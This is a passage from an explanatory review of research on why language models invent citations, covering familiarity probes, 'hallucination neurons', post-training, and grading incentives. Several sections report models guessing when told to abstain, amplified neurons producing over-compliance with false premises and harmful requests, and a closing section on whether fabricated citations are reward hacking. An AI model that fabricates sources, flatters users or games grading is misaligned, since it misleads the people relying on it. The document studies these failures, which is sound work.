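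The closest test is in *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026), which gave models the title and year of 9,108 papers and asked for the authors. The error rate was the share of names that were wrong or missing. If the real authors are A, B and C and the model gives A and D, then B, C and D are errors, so the rate is three out of four, or 0.75. For papers with at most two citations, the rate was above 0.98 in all three commercial models tested. For the most cited papers, it was 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

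The researchers then examined the internal activity of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, at the last token before the answer. This activity predicted about 60% of the variation in papers' citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% for the wording of the title. Error rates were higher for papers that the activity predicted had few citations. When the researchers suppressed this citation signal, the model made more errors on papers whose authors it had named correctly without the suppression.

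Models therefore seem to have a familiarity signal for papers that affects recall, much as Ferrando and colleagues found for athletes and films. But the instructions required a list of names, so the study can't show whether the signal would otherwise have led to a refusal. GPT-4o could often pick the right author list from four options even when it couldn't produce the names itself.

### Familiar names and unreliable answers

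In the Karpathy example, Haiku recognised a name but lacked the fact the user wanted. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured how large this gap can be in Bielik, a family of Polish models. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka asked the models who or what 42 well-known names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented names referred to.

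Brzezinka read familiarity from the models' activity before they produced any answer. One method was an ordinary probe. Another measured how far the activity in a layer was concentrated in a few neurons:

concentration = Σpᵢ², where pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σaⱼ²

Here aᵢ is the activity of one neuron. The concentration is 1 if only one neuron is active and 0.001 if 1,000 neurons are equally active. The better of this measure and a related one separated well-known names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 across all the models and kinds of name.

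Brzezinka also checked the models' answers about athletes. The table shows how well the probe separated well-known athletes from invented ones, and how many of the 42 well-known athletes each model described correctly in all five attempts. The lenient count ignores omissions and minor slips, but not invented achievements.

| Model size (parameters) | Familiarity probe (AUROC) | Correct, strict count | Correct, lenient count |
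|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's activity almost perfectly separates famous athletes from invented ones, but by the strict count the model described none of the famous ones without error. In many of its errors, it identified the right person but added a false detail, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict count is somewhat too harsh, because it also includes as errors some answers that a length limit had cut off. But even by the lenient count, accuracy rises steeply with model size, while familiarity is near its maximum even in the smallest model. Recognising a name apparently takes a much smaller model than recalling facts about the person.

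The models almost never acted on this signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of which were about invented people, the models refused twice and hedged once.

It is much harder to tell from a model's activity whether its answer about a familiar name will be right. Among the well-known athletes, Brzezinka's probes separated correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.93, depending on the model and the threshold, but these figures are very uncertain because there were only 42 athletes. Ferrando and colleagues had searched for a similar signal in an older Gemma model, and their best feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. That feature was also active on ordinary text about things nobody has disclosed, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation".

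The near-perfect scores partly reflect the choice of names, since famous names are easy to tell from invented ones. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts*, Brzezinka used 1,200 real names at ten levels of popularity and 240 invented ones. For the largest model in each of four families, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.93. A classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79, so a probe may partly be detecting how plausible a name looks.

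Of those four models, only Gemma-4-12B ever refused. In the experiment with athletes, without any push, it refused to answer about 81% of the obscure real ones, 64% of the invented ones and 24% of the well-known ones. It made up answers about the remaining invented athletes. The well-known athletes it refused to answer about were mostly those that its activity marked as less familiar. Surprisingly, it refused more often for obscure real athletes than for invented ones, but with 42 names in each group this could be chance.

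Gemma's refusals also depended on the kind of question. On the larger set of names, it refused between 52% and 64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% for cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about biographies, in addition to the familiarity signal. If that caution doesn't extend to references, a model could decline to describe an obscure researcher but readily supply a title for one of that researcher's papers.

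Commercial models also sometimes claim to recognise names that researchers have made up. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three models the names of 995 public figures, along with several control names for each, and asked whether they recognised a specific person, telling them not to guess. Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed to recognise 19.9% of the made-up names, GPT-5.6 Luna 14.5% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 5.1%. Claude also recognised fewer of the real public figures (92.7%, against nearly 99% for the other two), so it may simply require more familiarity before it says yes.

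Some of these claims may be correct. Wang and Song excluded control names that belong to notable people, but an ordinary full name often belongs to someone, and a model may have read about that person. The study also measured what the models reported, which may differ from their internal recognition. Even so, a plausible name is sometimes enough for a model to claim that it knows a particular person.

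### Famous authors, forgotten papers and generic case names

If a familiar name suppresses refusal, models should invent the most papers for authors whose names appear in the training data far more often than the titles of their works. Karpathy may be one such author, because he is known for his lectures and his work at Tesla and OpenAI as well as for his papers. The model refuses when the author is unknown to it, as with Batson, and it can recall a real paper when an author's papers are as famous as the author.

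A model may recognise a famous author's name without remembering the author's minor works, which should make it more likely to fabricate details about them. This may be why three popular models gave wrong titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this prediction, although it covers facts from Wikidata and not references. The researchers sorted the errors of two open models by how much each error depended on the name in the question, which they measured by blocking the model's attention to the name and checking how much its prediction changed. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using a real association between the two, as it would if it correctly said he had studied there. A model that says an unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland is guessing, mostly without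 using her name.

Llama 3 8B was right 5% of the time for the least popular names and 52% of the time for the most popular. Errors based on a real association made up 1% of its answers for the least popular names and 14% for the most popular. Fame therefore made the model more accurate overall, but it also raised the share of errors that were based on a real association, from about 1% to 29%.

Errors based on association are harder to catch than guesses. Methods that look for errors in Llama's internal activity detected guesses with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but errors based on association with only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues also trained models to refuse instead of making each kind of error, and refusals reached 82% for guesses and 33% for errors based on association. Linking Karpathy to the ImageNet paper looks like an error based on association, since both belong to the same field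 and period.

Zhao and colleagues found that the real researchers named in hallucinated references tend to be unusually productive. This also fits the idea that recognition plays a role, but a simpler explanation is that a model that generates likely text will produce prominent names more often whether or not it recognizes them. A better test would be to ask models for papers by authors of varying fame and count refusals, inventions and correct answers separately. If recognition matters, the share of inventions should rise with an author's fame and then fall.

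The parts of a case name can be familiar even if the case does not exist. The six invented opinions in *Mata v. Avianca* all pair an ordinary surname with a real airline, as in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and *Miller v. United Airlines*. Thousands of real cases have names like these. If a model's recognition responds to the parts of a name, the model could treat an invented case as known.

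The unknown-name feature in Gemma was active on "Turquoise Submarine" even though both words are common, which is evidence against this. But that title distorts the name of one very famous song, and *Miller v. United Airlines* doesn't distort any particular name. The near-interchangeable names that Wang and Song made up may be a closer comparison, and two of the three models answered that they recognised 14% to 20% of those.

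The length of case names and titles could also affect whether a model recognizes them. Ferrando and colleagues measured familiarity at the last token of a name, but *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models do not generally store a whole name there. Frequent names were easier to recover from the last token than rare ones. The last token of a case name might be part of "Airlines" or "Inc.", which does little to identify the case.

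Most requests for sources do not name an author or a case. Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT to "provide case law" on a legal argument, so his request contained no case name for the model to recognize as familiar or unfamiliar. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that familiar topics can suppress the default refusal just as familiar names do. A model trained on a lot of text about airline liability would then start to answer, and would have to name a case whether or not it remembered a relevant one. This would explain why nearly all the models in *LegalCiteBench* almost always named a specific case when they did not know the right one, but no one has traced the circuit for this kind of request.

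When a model is asked for a quotation, the name it recognizes is usually the speaker's. A model has seen Justin Trudeau's name many times, but that isn't evidence that it has memorized a particular sentence of his. Exact wording is much harder to recall than facts, so the gap between familiarity and knowledge should be wider for quotations than for papers. A model should therefore be especially likely to invent a quotation when asked for a famous person's words on a specific subject, and should refuse more often when the person is obscure.

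## Traces of fabrication in a model's internal activity

Entity recognition, which concerns a name in the question, affects whether a model answers at all. A model's internal activity may also show whether a reference it has written is false. Probes can detect false references fairly well, but they may be picking up something that accompanies fabrication, such as an obscure name, rather than the fabrication itself. It is also unclear whether false references share a signal with other false statements.

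### Probes for each part of a reference

Chen and colleagues, who had checked model-written references field by field, trained probes on one of their models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They put each finished reference into a fixed format with tags around every field and ran it through the model again. For each field, such as the title, they recorded the model's activity at every token and trained a separate probe at each layer to predict whether the field was correct. No topic appeared in both the training and the test data, and half of the examples were correct.

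The probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 when tested on the citation field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. A probe that detects false titles is therefore almost useless for detecting false author lists. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field differently.

The probes' poor transfer between fields is somewhat surprising, because an invented paper usually has the wrong title, authors and DOI, and a general signal that the paper doesn't exist should help with all three. But the test could miss such a signal. Titles consist of ordinary words, author lists of names and DOIs mostly of digits, so the model's activity differs between fields regardless of accuracy. A probe fitted to one kind of token may therefore fail on another even if both carry a common signal. Training one probe on four fields and testing it on the fifth would be a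 fairer test. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-Small-24B, the probes transferred noticeably better between fields, so the sharp separation may be specific to Qwen.

The scores at different layers raise another doubt. The earliest of Qwen's 64 layers have combined little information, so their activity mostly reflects which words are present. Yet the probe for years was most accurate at layer 2, with an AUROC of 0.830, and declined to 0.790 by layer 62. It could do quite well from the written year alone, since models' references with recent dates are much more likely to be false. The probe for authors scored at least 0.892 at every layer, and it may partly have learned which names tend to appear in correct references. Separating the topics doesn't prevent this, because prominent researchers publish on many topics.

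Some of the signal appears only in later layers. The score for authors rises from 0.892 at layer 8 to 0.935 at layer 46, and the score for titles is highest in the last layer, at 0.888. These later gains are harder to explain by the words alone, but they are small. Naser's classifier of surface features reached 0.876, but on a different set of references, so measuring how much the internal activity adds would require comparing the probes with a classifier that uses only the text of the same references.

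The probes also read each field only after the model has written it, so they can't show that the model was already likely to write a false reference before it did.

### A general truthfulness probe

A probe trained on ordinary facts should detect false references if they share a signal with other false statements. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi tested this on Tulu 3 8B. Naboulsi had registered a plan to use the 70-billion-parameter version but had no money left to run it, and could run even the 8B model only in compressed form.

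Naboulsi trained the probe on 4,026 true and false statements from a collection of common misconceptions and a set of science questions. It scored 0.947 on similar statements outside the training set. Naboulsi then applied it to 4,587 citations from the model's own answers, about half of them fabricated, and it scored 0.434. No layer gave a score above 0.528. When Naboulsi shuffled the labels before training, the resulting probes scored between 0.398 and 0.625 on the citations, so 0.434 is no different from chance.

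A probe trained on citations did much better than the truthfulness probe, scoring 0.886 on citations from questions it had not seen in training. The model's internal activity therefore contains information about which citations are fabricated, but the truthfulness probe doesn't detect it.

The citation probe appears to detect more than question difficulty, though harder questions could lead to more fabrication. Naboulsi measured difficulty by how often the base model answered a question with any citation. A second probe, trained to predict this measure, separated fabricated from real citations with an AUROC of only 0.522. On questions that were about obscure works or had no correct answer, the citation probe scored 0.895 and the difficulty probe 0.530.

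This control is weaker than it looks. Its measure is based on four answers per question, so it has only five levels, and it describes the question rather than the work the model cites. Naboulsi's citation probe may therefore detect how familiar a work is, as the signal Zhong and colleagues found in two other models seems to do.

Errors in the labels could strengthen this effect. A language model with web search labelled most of the citations as real or fabricated. Naboulsi checked 60 citations from the wider study that the model had labelled as fabricated, and 12 of the labels were wrong. The search presumably misses real works most often when they are obscure. If so, a probe that detects obscurity would be scored as correct when it agreed with those wrong labels.

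### Invented names in long answers

References often appear in long answers that mix true and false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. They collected long answers from five open models, using prompts that included about 1,000 requests for text with references throughout and another 500 prompts about landmark American court cases. They chose landmark cases because models often refused to discuss less famous ones, which fits the idea that unfamiliar names trigger refusals.

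Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each name, date and citation and labelled it as supported or not. In a test with planted errors, it found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details.

The researchers tested the probes on prompts about medicine, law, citations and biographies. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe scored 0.894. The score rose to 0.927 when the researchers also trained a small set of extra weights inside the model. The model's uncertainty about its next token, a common warning signal, scored only 0.739. These scores combine all four kinds of prompt, so they don't show how well the probes work on citations alone.

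Even the better probe missed about a fifth of the false details at a threshold where it also flagged a tenth of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues also note that many false statements connect real things incorrectly. In a misgrounded citation, for example, the source exists, so there is no invented name for the probe to flag.

The same method also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although its training examples were names, dates and similar details. The simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.864 on Llama 3.3 70B. This transfer suggests that the signal is fairly general, which seems to conflict with Naboulsi's result. The training data may explain the difference. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on answers that models had written, whereas Naboulsi's truthfulness probe was trained on ready-made statements. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes trained on short trivia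 answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Naboulsi's probe may therefore have failed partly because it was tested on the model's own writing, and not only because it was tested on citations instead of facts.

### Why a readable signal is not knowledge

The preregistered plan for *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* ruled out any claim that a successful probe shows a model knows a citation is fake.

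An experiment by Obeso and colleagues supports this caution. They had each of their five models read answers written by the other four, and applied the reading model's probe. The scores were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than for the model's own answers. A model reading another model's text has no record of how that text was produced, so its probe has to rely on what the model has learned about the subject or on features of the text itself. The probe may work in much the same way when a model reads its own answer, in which case it measures how unfamiliar or implausible the text is, not whether the model made it up.

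The models also can't report most of what the probes detect. Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether selected sentences from the models' long answers contained hallucinations. The replies had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for short trivia answers. Training the models to answer this question helped only slightly.

Monitoring software may still be able to use a signal that the model can't report. Obeso and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer difficult factual questions and stopped it whenever the probe's score at any token passed a threshold. This reduced the share of questions the model attempted from 76.1% to 19.1% and raised its accuracy on those attempts from 27.9% to 50.4%. For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but correct answers also fell from about 212 to 96. The researchers consider this loss of correct answers too large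 for practical use.

Training a probe can also change what a model writes. When Obeso and colleagues trained the extra weights with few restrictions, some answers became more cautious. In one example, the model gave the wrong name for a referee, then immediately added that it could not confirm the name. They give only a few examples and did not measure how often answers changed in this way.

### Neurons that predict false answers

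Some researchers have tried to narrow the signal down to single neurons. In each layer of a language model, thousands of neurons each add a fixed direction to the layer's output, in proportion to how active they are. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, measured how much each neuron contributes at a given token:

contribution = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

Here a is the neuron's activity, w is the direction it adds, y is the combined output of the layer's neurons, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. If a neuron has an activity of 3 and a direction of length 0.5, and the layer's output has length 30, the neuron's contribution is 3 × 0.5 / 30 = 0.05.

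Gao and colleagues asked six models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, and measured every neuron's contribution while the model wrote the words that gave the answer. They fitted a regression that predicts wrong answers and sets most neurons' weights to zero. Fewer than one neuron in 1,000 had a weight that predicted wrong answers, and they named these H-neurons.

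In Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier based on these H-neurons correctly classified 82.7% of trivia answers, 74.3% of biomedical answers, and 96.7% of answers to questions about invented things, such as who makes a medicine called "volor pri octacap". A classifier based on the same number of random neurons scored 68.4%, 66.9% and 69.6%. The result for invented things did not hold in Llama 3.1 8B, where the H-neurons scored 43.1% and random neurons 50.6%. Because the proper response to a question about an invented medicine is to decline, the classifier may partly be distinguishing answers from refusals.

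The researchers then amplified the H-neurons. The models generally became more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of the truth. The neurons also predicted false answers in the base models, so post-training does not seem to create them. The experiments did not include citations, but if this account is right, a model that invents a reference is complying too readily with a request for one.

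Later studies give less support to the idea of a single mechanism. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested the method on trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. Switching the neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points. However, most of the tasks other than trivia asked the models to choose a category or an option, and choosing wrongly is quite different from inventing a fact.

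*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original experiment and found better transfer. In Gemma 3 4B, classifiers trained on one set of factual questions scored 0.63 to 0.87 on two others. But the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons the regression selected across the three sets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons it left out, and repeating the selection on resampled data gave a substantially different list. Switching the selected neurons off lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons affect the model's answers, but accuracy should have risen if the neurons caused false answers.

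Naboulsi's truthfulness probe fails on citations, but this may be only weak evidence that fabricated citations are a distinct kind of error, because probes also fail after other changes of task. In the tests by Vaddi and Vaddi, classifiers trained on trivia did poorly on law, and in Qwen, probes don't even transfer from a paper's title to its authors. A more informative test would be to train one probe on other inventions, such as nonexistent medicines, and another on mistakes about real things, and compare how well they detect fabricated citations.

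### Amplifying and switching off the neurons

Chen and colleagues adapted the method of Gao and colleagues to references. They averaged each neuron's contribution over the tokens of a field and fitted a regression to predict whether the field was wrong. With 1,769,472 neurons to choose from, they added a penalty to keep the selection small:

penalty = α × (0.8 × Σ|wᵢ| + 0.1 × Σwᵢ²)

Here wᵢ is the regression's weight for neuron i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum of absolute values pushes most weights to exactly zero. The sum of squares makes the regression more likely to keep groups of similar neurons together, where it might otherwise pick one arbitrarily. This partly addresses the problem Cavus and colleagues found in the original method.

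The researchers then repeated the regression on 20 random halves of the data and kept only the neurons that it selected in more than 60% of the runs. Of these, they used the ones whose activity predicted an error. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed the filter.

To test whether these neurons cause errors, the researchers multiplied the neurons' activity by a constant while Qwen wrote new references. The table shows the percentage of references in which each field was correct. The last column gives the results when they instead switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

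| Field | Neurons selected | Unchanged | Amplified fourfold | Switched off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 4.7 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 27.7 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 31.6 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 38.1 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Amplifying the neurons reduced accuracy in every field, and switching off the title neurons raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons help cause false citations and that suppressing them could reduce errors.

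The evidence for an improvement is weak. Each condition had about 100 references, so the gain for titles amounts to six or seven references. Even if the references were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time, and they were probably not independent, since they covered ten topics. Accuracy rose noticeably only for titles and authors, and it fell for years and venues.

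The comparison with random neurons gave p = 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test treated each field as one observation, and the researchers excluded venues because that field was a tie. With four fields left, the lowest p-value this test can give is 1/16, or about 0.062, so it could not have reached the threshold however large the effect was. The result is therefore weak evidence either for or against an effect.

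The random neurons are also a strange baseline. Switching off at most a few hundred of nearly 1.8 million neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points. Perhaps any small disturbance changes which papers the model lists, and some lists happen to be easier than others. If so, a gain of 6.5 points could arise the same way.

Amplification has a much larger effect, but this effect may not be specific to false references. The researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so the collapse in accuracy could come from amplifying any set of influential neurons too strongly. Doubling the activity of the title neurons lowered title accuracy only to 73.2%. Quadrupling it also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage than a tendency to invent titles. The output still kept the required format 99% of the time, so the model had not broken down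 completely.

The neurons also do not match their fields very well. Switching off the title neurons raised year accuracy from 48.5% to 54.5%, while switching off the year neurons lowered it to 46.5%. Switching off the title neurons may have helped because they influence which paper the model names. If the model then names papers it remembers better, it will also get the years right more often.

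## How post-training and requests for sources raise fabrication

In the open models with the best data on fabrication, post-training greatly increased the share of answers that contain a fabricated citation, and asking for sources increased it further. Post-training does make models less likely to repeat some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and developers could also use it to teach a model to admit that it doesn't know a source.

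### The incentive to guess

According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, models guess for the same reason that students do in exams. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of naming the right reference scores 0.3 on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Guessing would still score higher if the chance were 1%. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when it is unsure, and a developer who wants high scores will favour the model that guesses.

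The paper examines ten popular tests of science, mathematics, programming and other skills. Nine of them mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, a language model grades answers on a scale, and saying "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with some false details.

The proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess then has an expected score of:

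p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This average score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula). The citation with a 30% chance of being correct now scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75% confidence, guessing and abstaining both score zero on average.

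The penalty only works if the grader notices the error, which is a particular problem for citations. Suppose a grader checks one reference in ten and gives the others full marks. The same guess then scores 0.1 × (−1.8) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.72 on average. The grader would have to check about 36% of references before abstaining scored better. A grader who never checks gives an invented reference the same score as a real one, which encourages fabrication more than right-or-wrong marking does.

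"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that guessing is the best strategy on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", but it doesn't train any models to show that such tests cause fabrication. None of the ten tests it reviews is specifically about citations, so for them to cause fabricated citations, a habit of guessing at multiple-choice questions would have to carry over to requests for sources. Models do sometimes guess when told not to. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

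### Fabrication across the stages of post-training

Naboulsi, whose probes detected fabricated citations in Tulu 3 8B, also ran the most direct test of whether post-training increases fabrication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* uses 900 questions about US federal court cases, medical research and other academic research. Each field has 100 questions about well-known works, 100 about obscure real works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 about works that do not exist. Naboulsi searched several databases to check that the invented works matched no real ones, and registered predictions before asking any model the questions.

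The main analysis covers 12 models from three families, Tulu 3 8B, Tulu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Their developers released a version from each stage of training:

- the base model;
- the model after fine-tuning on example answers;
- the model after further training on which of two answers is preferred;
- the final release.

Each model answered every question under four prompts, which produced 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation. An answer with no citations counted as not fabricated, on the grounds that abstaining is honest.

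For obscure real works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. Most of the rise came at the first stage, fine-tuning on example answers. Across all questions, the odds of a fabrication were about 10 times the base model's after that stage and about 17 times the base model's after each later stage.

The models also cited far more often after post-training. The base models included a citation in 5% to 21% of their answers, depending on the model family, and the final releases did so in 76% to 84%. A model that cites nothing can't fabricate a citation, so the base models' low fabrication rate doesn't mean they were more careful.

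Naboulsi later added Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 72B, bringing the total to 15 models. Across all 15, the rise for obscure works was smaller, from 8.1% to 44.8%.

One of Naboulsi's registered predictions was that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure real works, but it rose about as steeply for well-known ones. Models seldom remember obscure works, but a real answer exists, so the incentive to make one up should be especially strong. If post-training had taught models to fabricate where it is advantageous, the effect should have been largest for these works. The experiment with 12 models had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, so its failure to find one is weak evidence against the prediction. With 15 models the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Both chances are lower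 after correction for multiple tests, but the results don't support the idea that post-training raises fabrication selectively.

### Asking for citations

The neutral prompt contained only the question, while another prompt also asked for at least two academic citations. For post-trained models, this request raised the estimated share of answers with a fabrication from 34% to 74%, and from 35% to 75% in the analysis with 15 models. Each model's weights were the same under both prompts, so differences in training can't explain the effect.

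The effect was mostly the opposite in the base models. The table shows the raw percentages of answers with a fabricated citation. These differ somewhat from the estimates because the estimates adjust for differences between models and questions.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B base | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 17.0 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 23.0 | 0.2 |
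| Qwen2.5 72B base | 47.8 | 71.7 |
| Nine post-trained models in the main analysis | 39.5 | 68.9 |

Three of the four base models fabricated less when asked for citations, largely because they stopped citing. A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so it may not carry out a request. The exception, the Qwen model, behaved like a post-trained model, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. Its original training data may already have contained many questions and instructions with answers. If so, knowing that a model is a base model doesn't help much in predicting how it will respond to a request.

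A request for citations might also raise fabrication by making answers longer, which leaves more room for references. To test this, Naboulsi used a third prompt that asked for a thorough answer of similar length but didn't mention sources. The post-trained models fabricated in 45% of these answers, about 28 percentage points less than when the prompt asked for citations, so length explains only a small part of the effect.

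The number of citations explains more of it. Across the 12 models, answers averaged 1.48 citations when the prompt requested sources and 0.97 when it requested a long answer. An answer counts as containing a fabrication if even one citation is fabricated, so each additional citation raises the rate. If 40% of a model's citations are false, independently of each other, 40% of its answers with one citation will contain a fabrication, and 64% of those with two will (1 − 0.6²). When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the difference between the effect of requesting sources on post-trained models and on base models shrank considerably but did not disappear.

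In *Mata v. Avianca*, too, the inventions began only when Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for case law.

The fourth prompt told the models that saying they were uncertain was better than giving a wrong citation. Under this prompt, 32% of answers contained a citation, compared with 68% under the neutral prompt. This suggests that models can be more selective about when they cite, although the figure also includes the base models and doesn't show how many of the omitted citations would have been false.

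### How far to trust the rates

Naboulsi checked citations with software that first searched five databases. In a sample of 50 citations, the results agreed with Naboulsi's own labels only 46% of the time. A language model with web search then reviewed the citations that the databases had not confirmed, which raised agreement to 96%. But 44 of the 50 were real, so labeling every citation real would have agreed 88% of the time.

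A second sample of 150 citations contained more fabrications. On this sample, the software had a weighted accuracy of 72%, compared with 55% for labeling every citation real. It found 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated.

Naboulsi at first accepted every citation that the databases had confirmed. After finding that 8 of 20 such citations were fabricated, Naboulsi had the language model review another 6,852. This correction raised the measured fabrication rate for post-trained models asked for citations from 57% to 74%, and widened the gap between that request and the request for a long answer from 13 points to 28. The direction of the results is the same with or without the correction, but their size depends heavily on the checking method.

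The language model's standards also seem to have shifted during labelling. It labelled 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and about 49% of the rest, although the mix of citations hardly changed. Naboulsi found no sign that this shift affected the training stages differently. The evidence is less clear for the prompts, because one of the tests showed a difference, almost all of it from the prompt that permitted uncertainty.

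False alarms probably make the gap between base and post-trained models look somewhat larger than it is. Each real but obscure paper a model cites is another chance for a false alarm, so a base model that cites nothing can't trigger one. This is unlikely to explain a rise from 5% to 57%, but it is another reason to treat the figures as approximate. Naboulsi was also the only person who labelled citations by hand, and the language model had no access to a case-law database.

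### More references, about the same memory

Chen and colleagues' study of false references seems to contradict these results. They found almost no difference between the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-30B. When asked for 15 references, the base model got every field right in 2.3% of its references and the instruct version in 3.1%.

The two studies measure different things. Chen and colleagues made both models fill in a fixed form for every reference, so neither could avoid citing, and measured how many references were correct. Naboulsi made citing optional and counted the answers that contained a fabrication. Both results would follow if post-training makes a model cite more often without improving its memory for references, because more of its answers would then contain fabrications while the share of correct references stayed about the same.

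This is probably the best explanation, but it depends on a single pair of models. The two may differ less than most such pairs, because the base model's developer also made the one base model in Naboulsi's study that behaved like a post-trained model. The two versions also differed more on shorter lists. When asked for five references, the base model got 19.2% of author lists right and the instruct version 15.5%, but the instruct version did better on DOIs (33.3% to 27.7%).

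Distillation, a kind of post-training in which a model learns from a larger model's worked solutions, does seem to damage recall. DeepSeek used it to train smaller reasoning models on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues compared two of these with ordinary instruct models of the same size and family. The table shows the percentage of references with each field correct when the models listed 15 references.

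| Model | Title | Authors | DOI | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruct | 29.1 | 7.1 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 10.9 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruct | 40.2 | 13.1 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 35.8 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 3.0 |

The smaller distilled model is much worse on every field. The larger one declines mainly on DOIs, and its author lists are no worse than before. A reference needs a correct DOI to count as entirely correct, so the decline in DOI accuracy may account for most of the drop from 8.0% to 3.0%.

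Chen and colleagues suggest that this training favours the structure of reasoning at the expense of memorized facts, but they did not test that explanation. The instruct models also went through a different kind of post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. Reasoning itself isn't necessarily harmful, since it helped GPT-5.5 in the test by Mobini and colleagues.

### Reward hacking or instruction-following

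Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to represent. Here the measure might be whether an answer looks well sourced rather than whether it is. If graders reward citations without checking them, training will favour models that cite more, whether or not the sources exist.

Naboulsi tested whether a simple judge would have this preference. The judge used only four features: the number of citations, their format, the plausibility of the author names, and the plausibility of the venue names. On 3,600 pairs of answers from the base and final versions of OLMo 2, it preferred the final version 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, its preference fell to 52%, and nearly all of these pairs were ties. The judge's preference therefore came mostly from the number of citations, and convincing details added very little.

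This shows that a reward for citing would favour the models that fabricate more, but not that any developer used such a reward. The judge was also trained on a set of Tulu 3 answers, half of them from post-trained models. If that training made it favour the post-trained models' answers, the result mainly confirms that post-training makes models in both families cite more.

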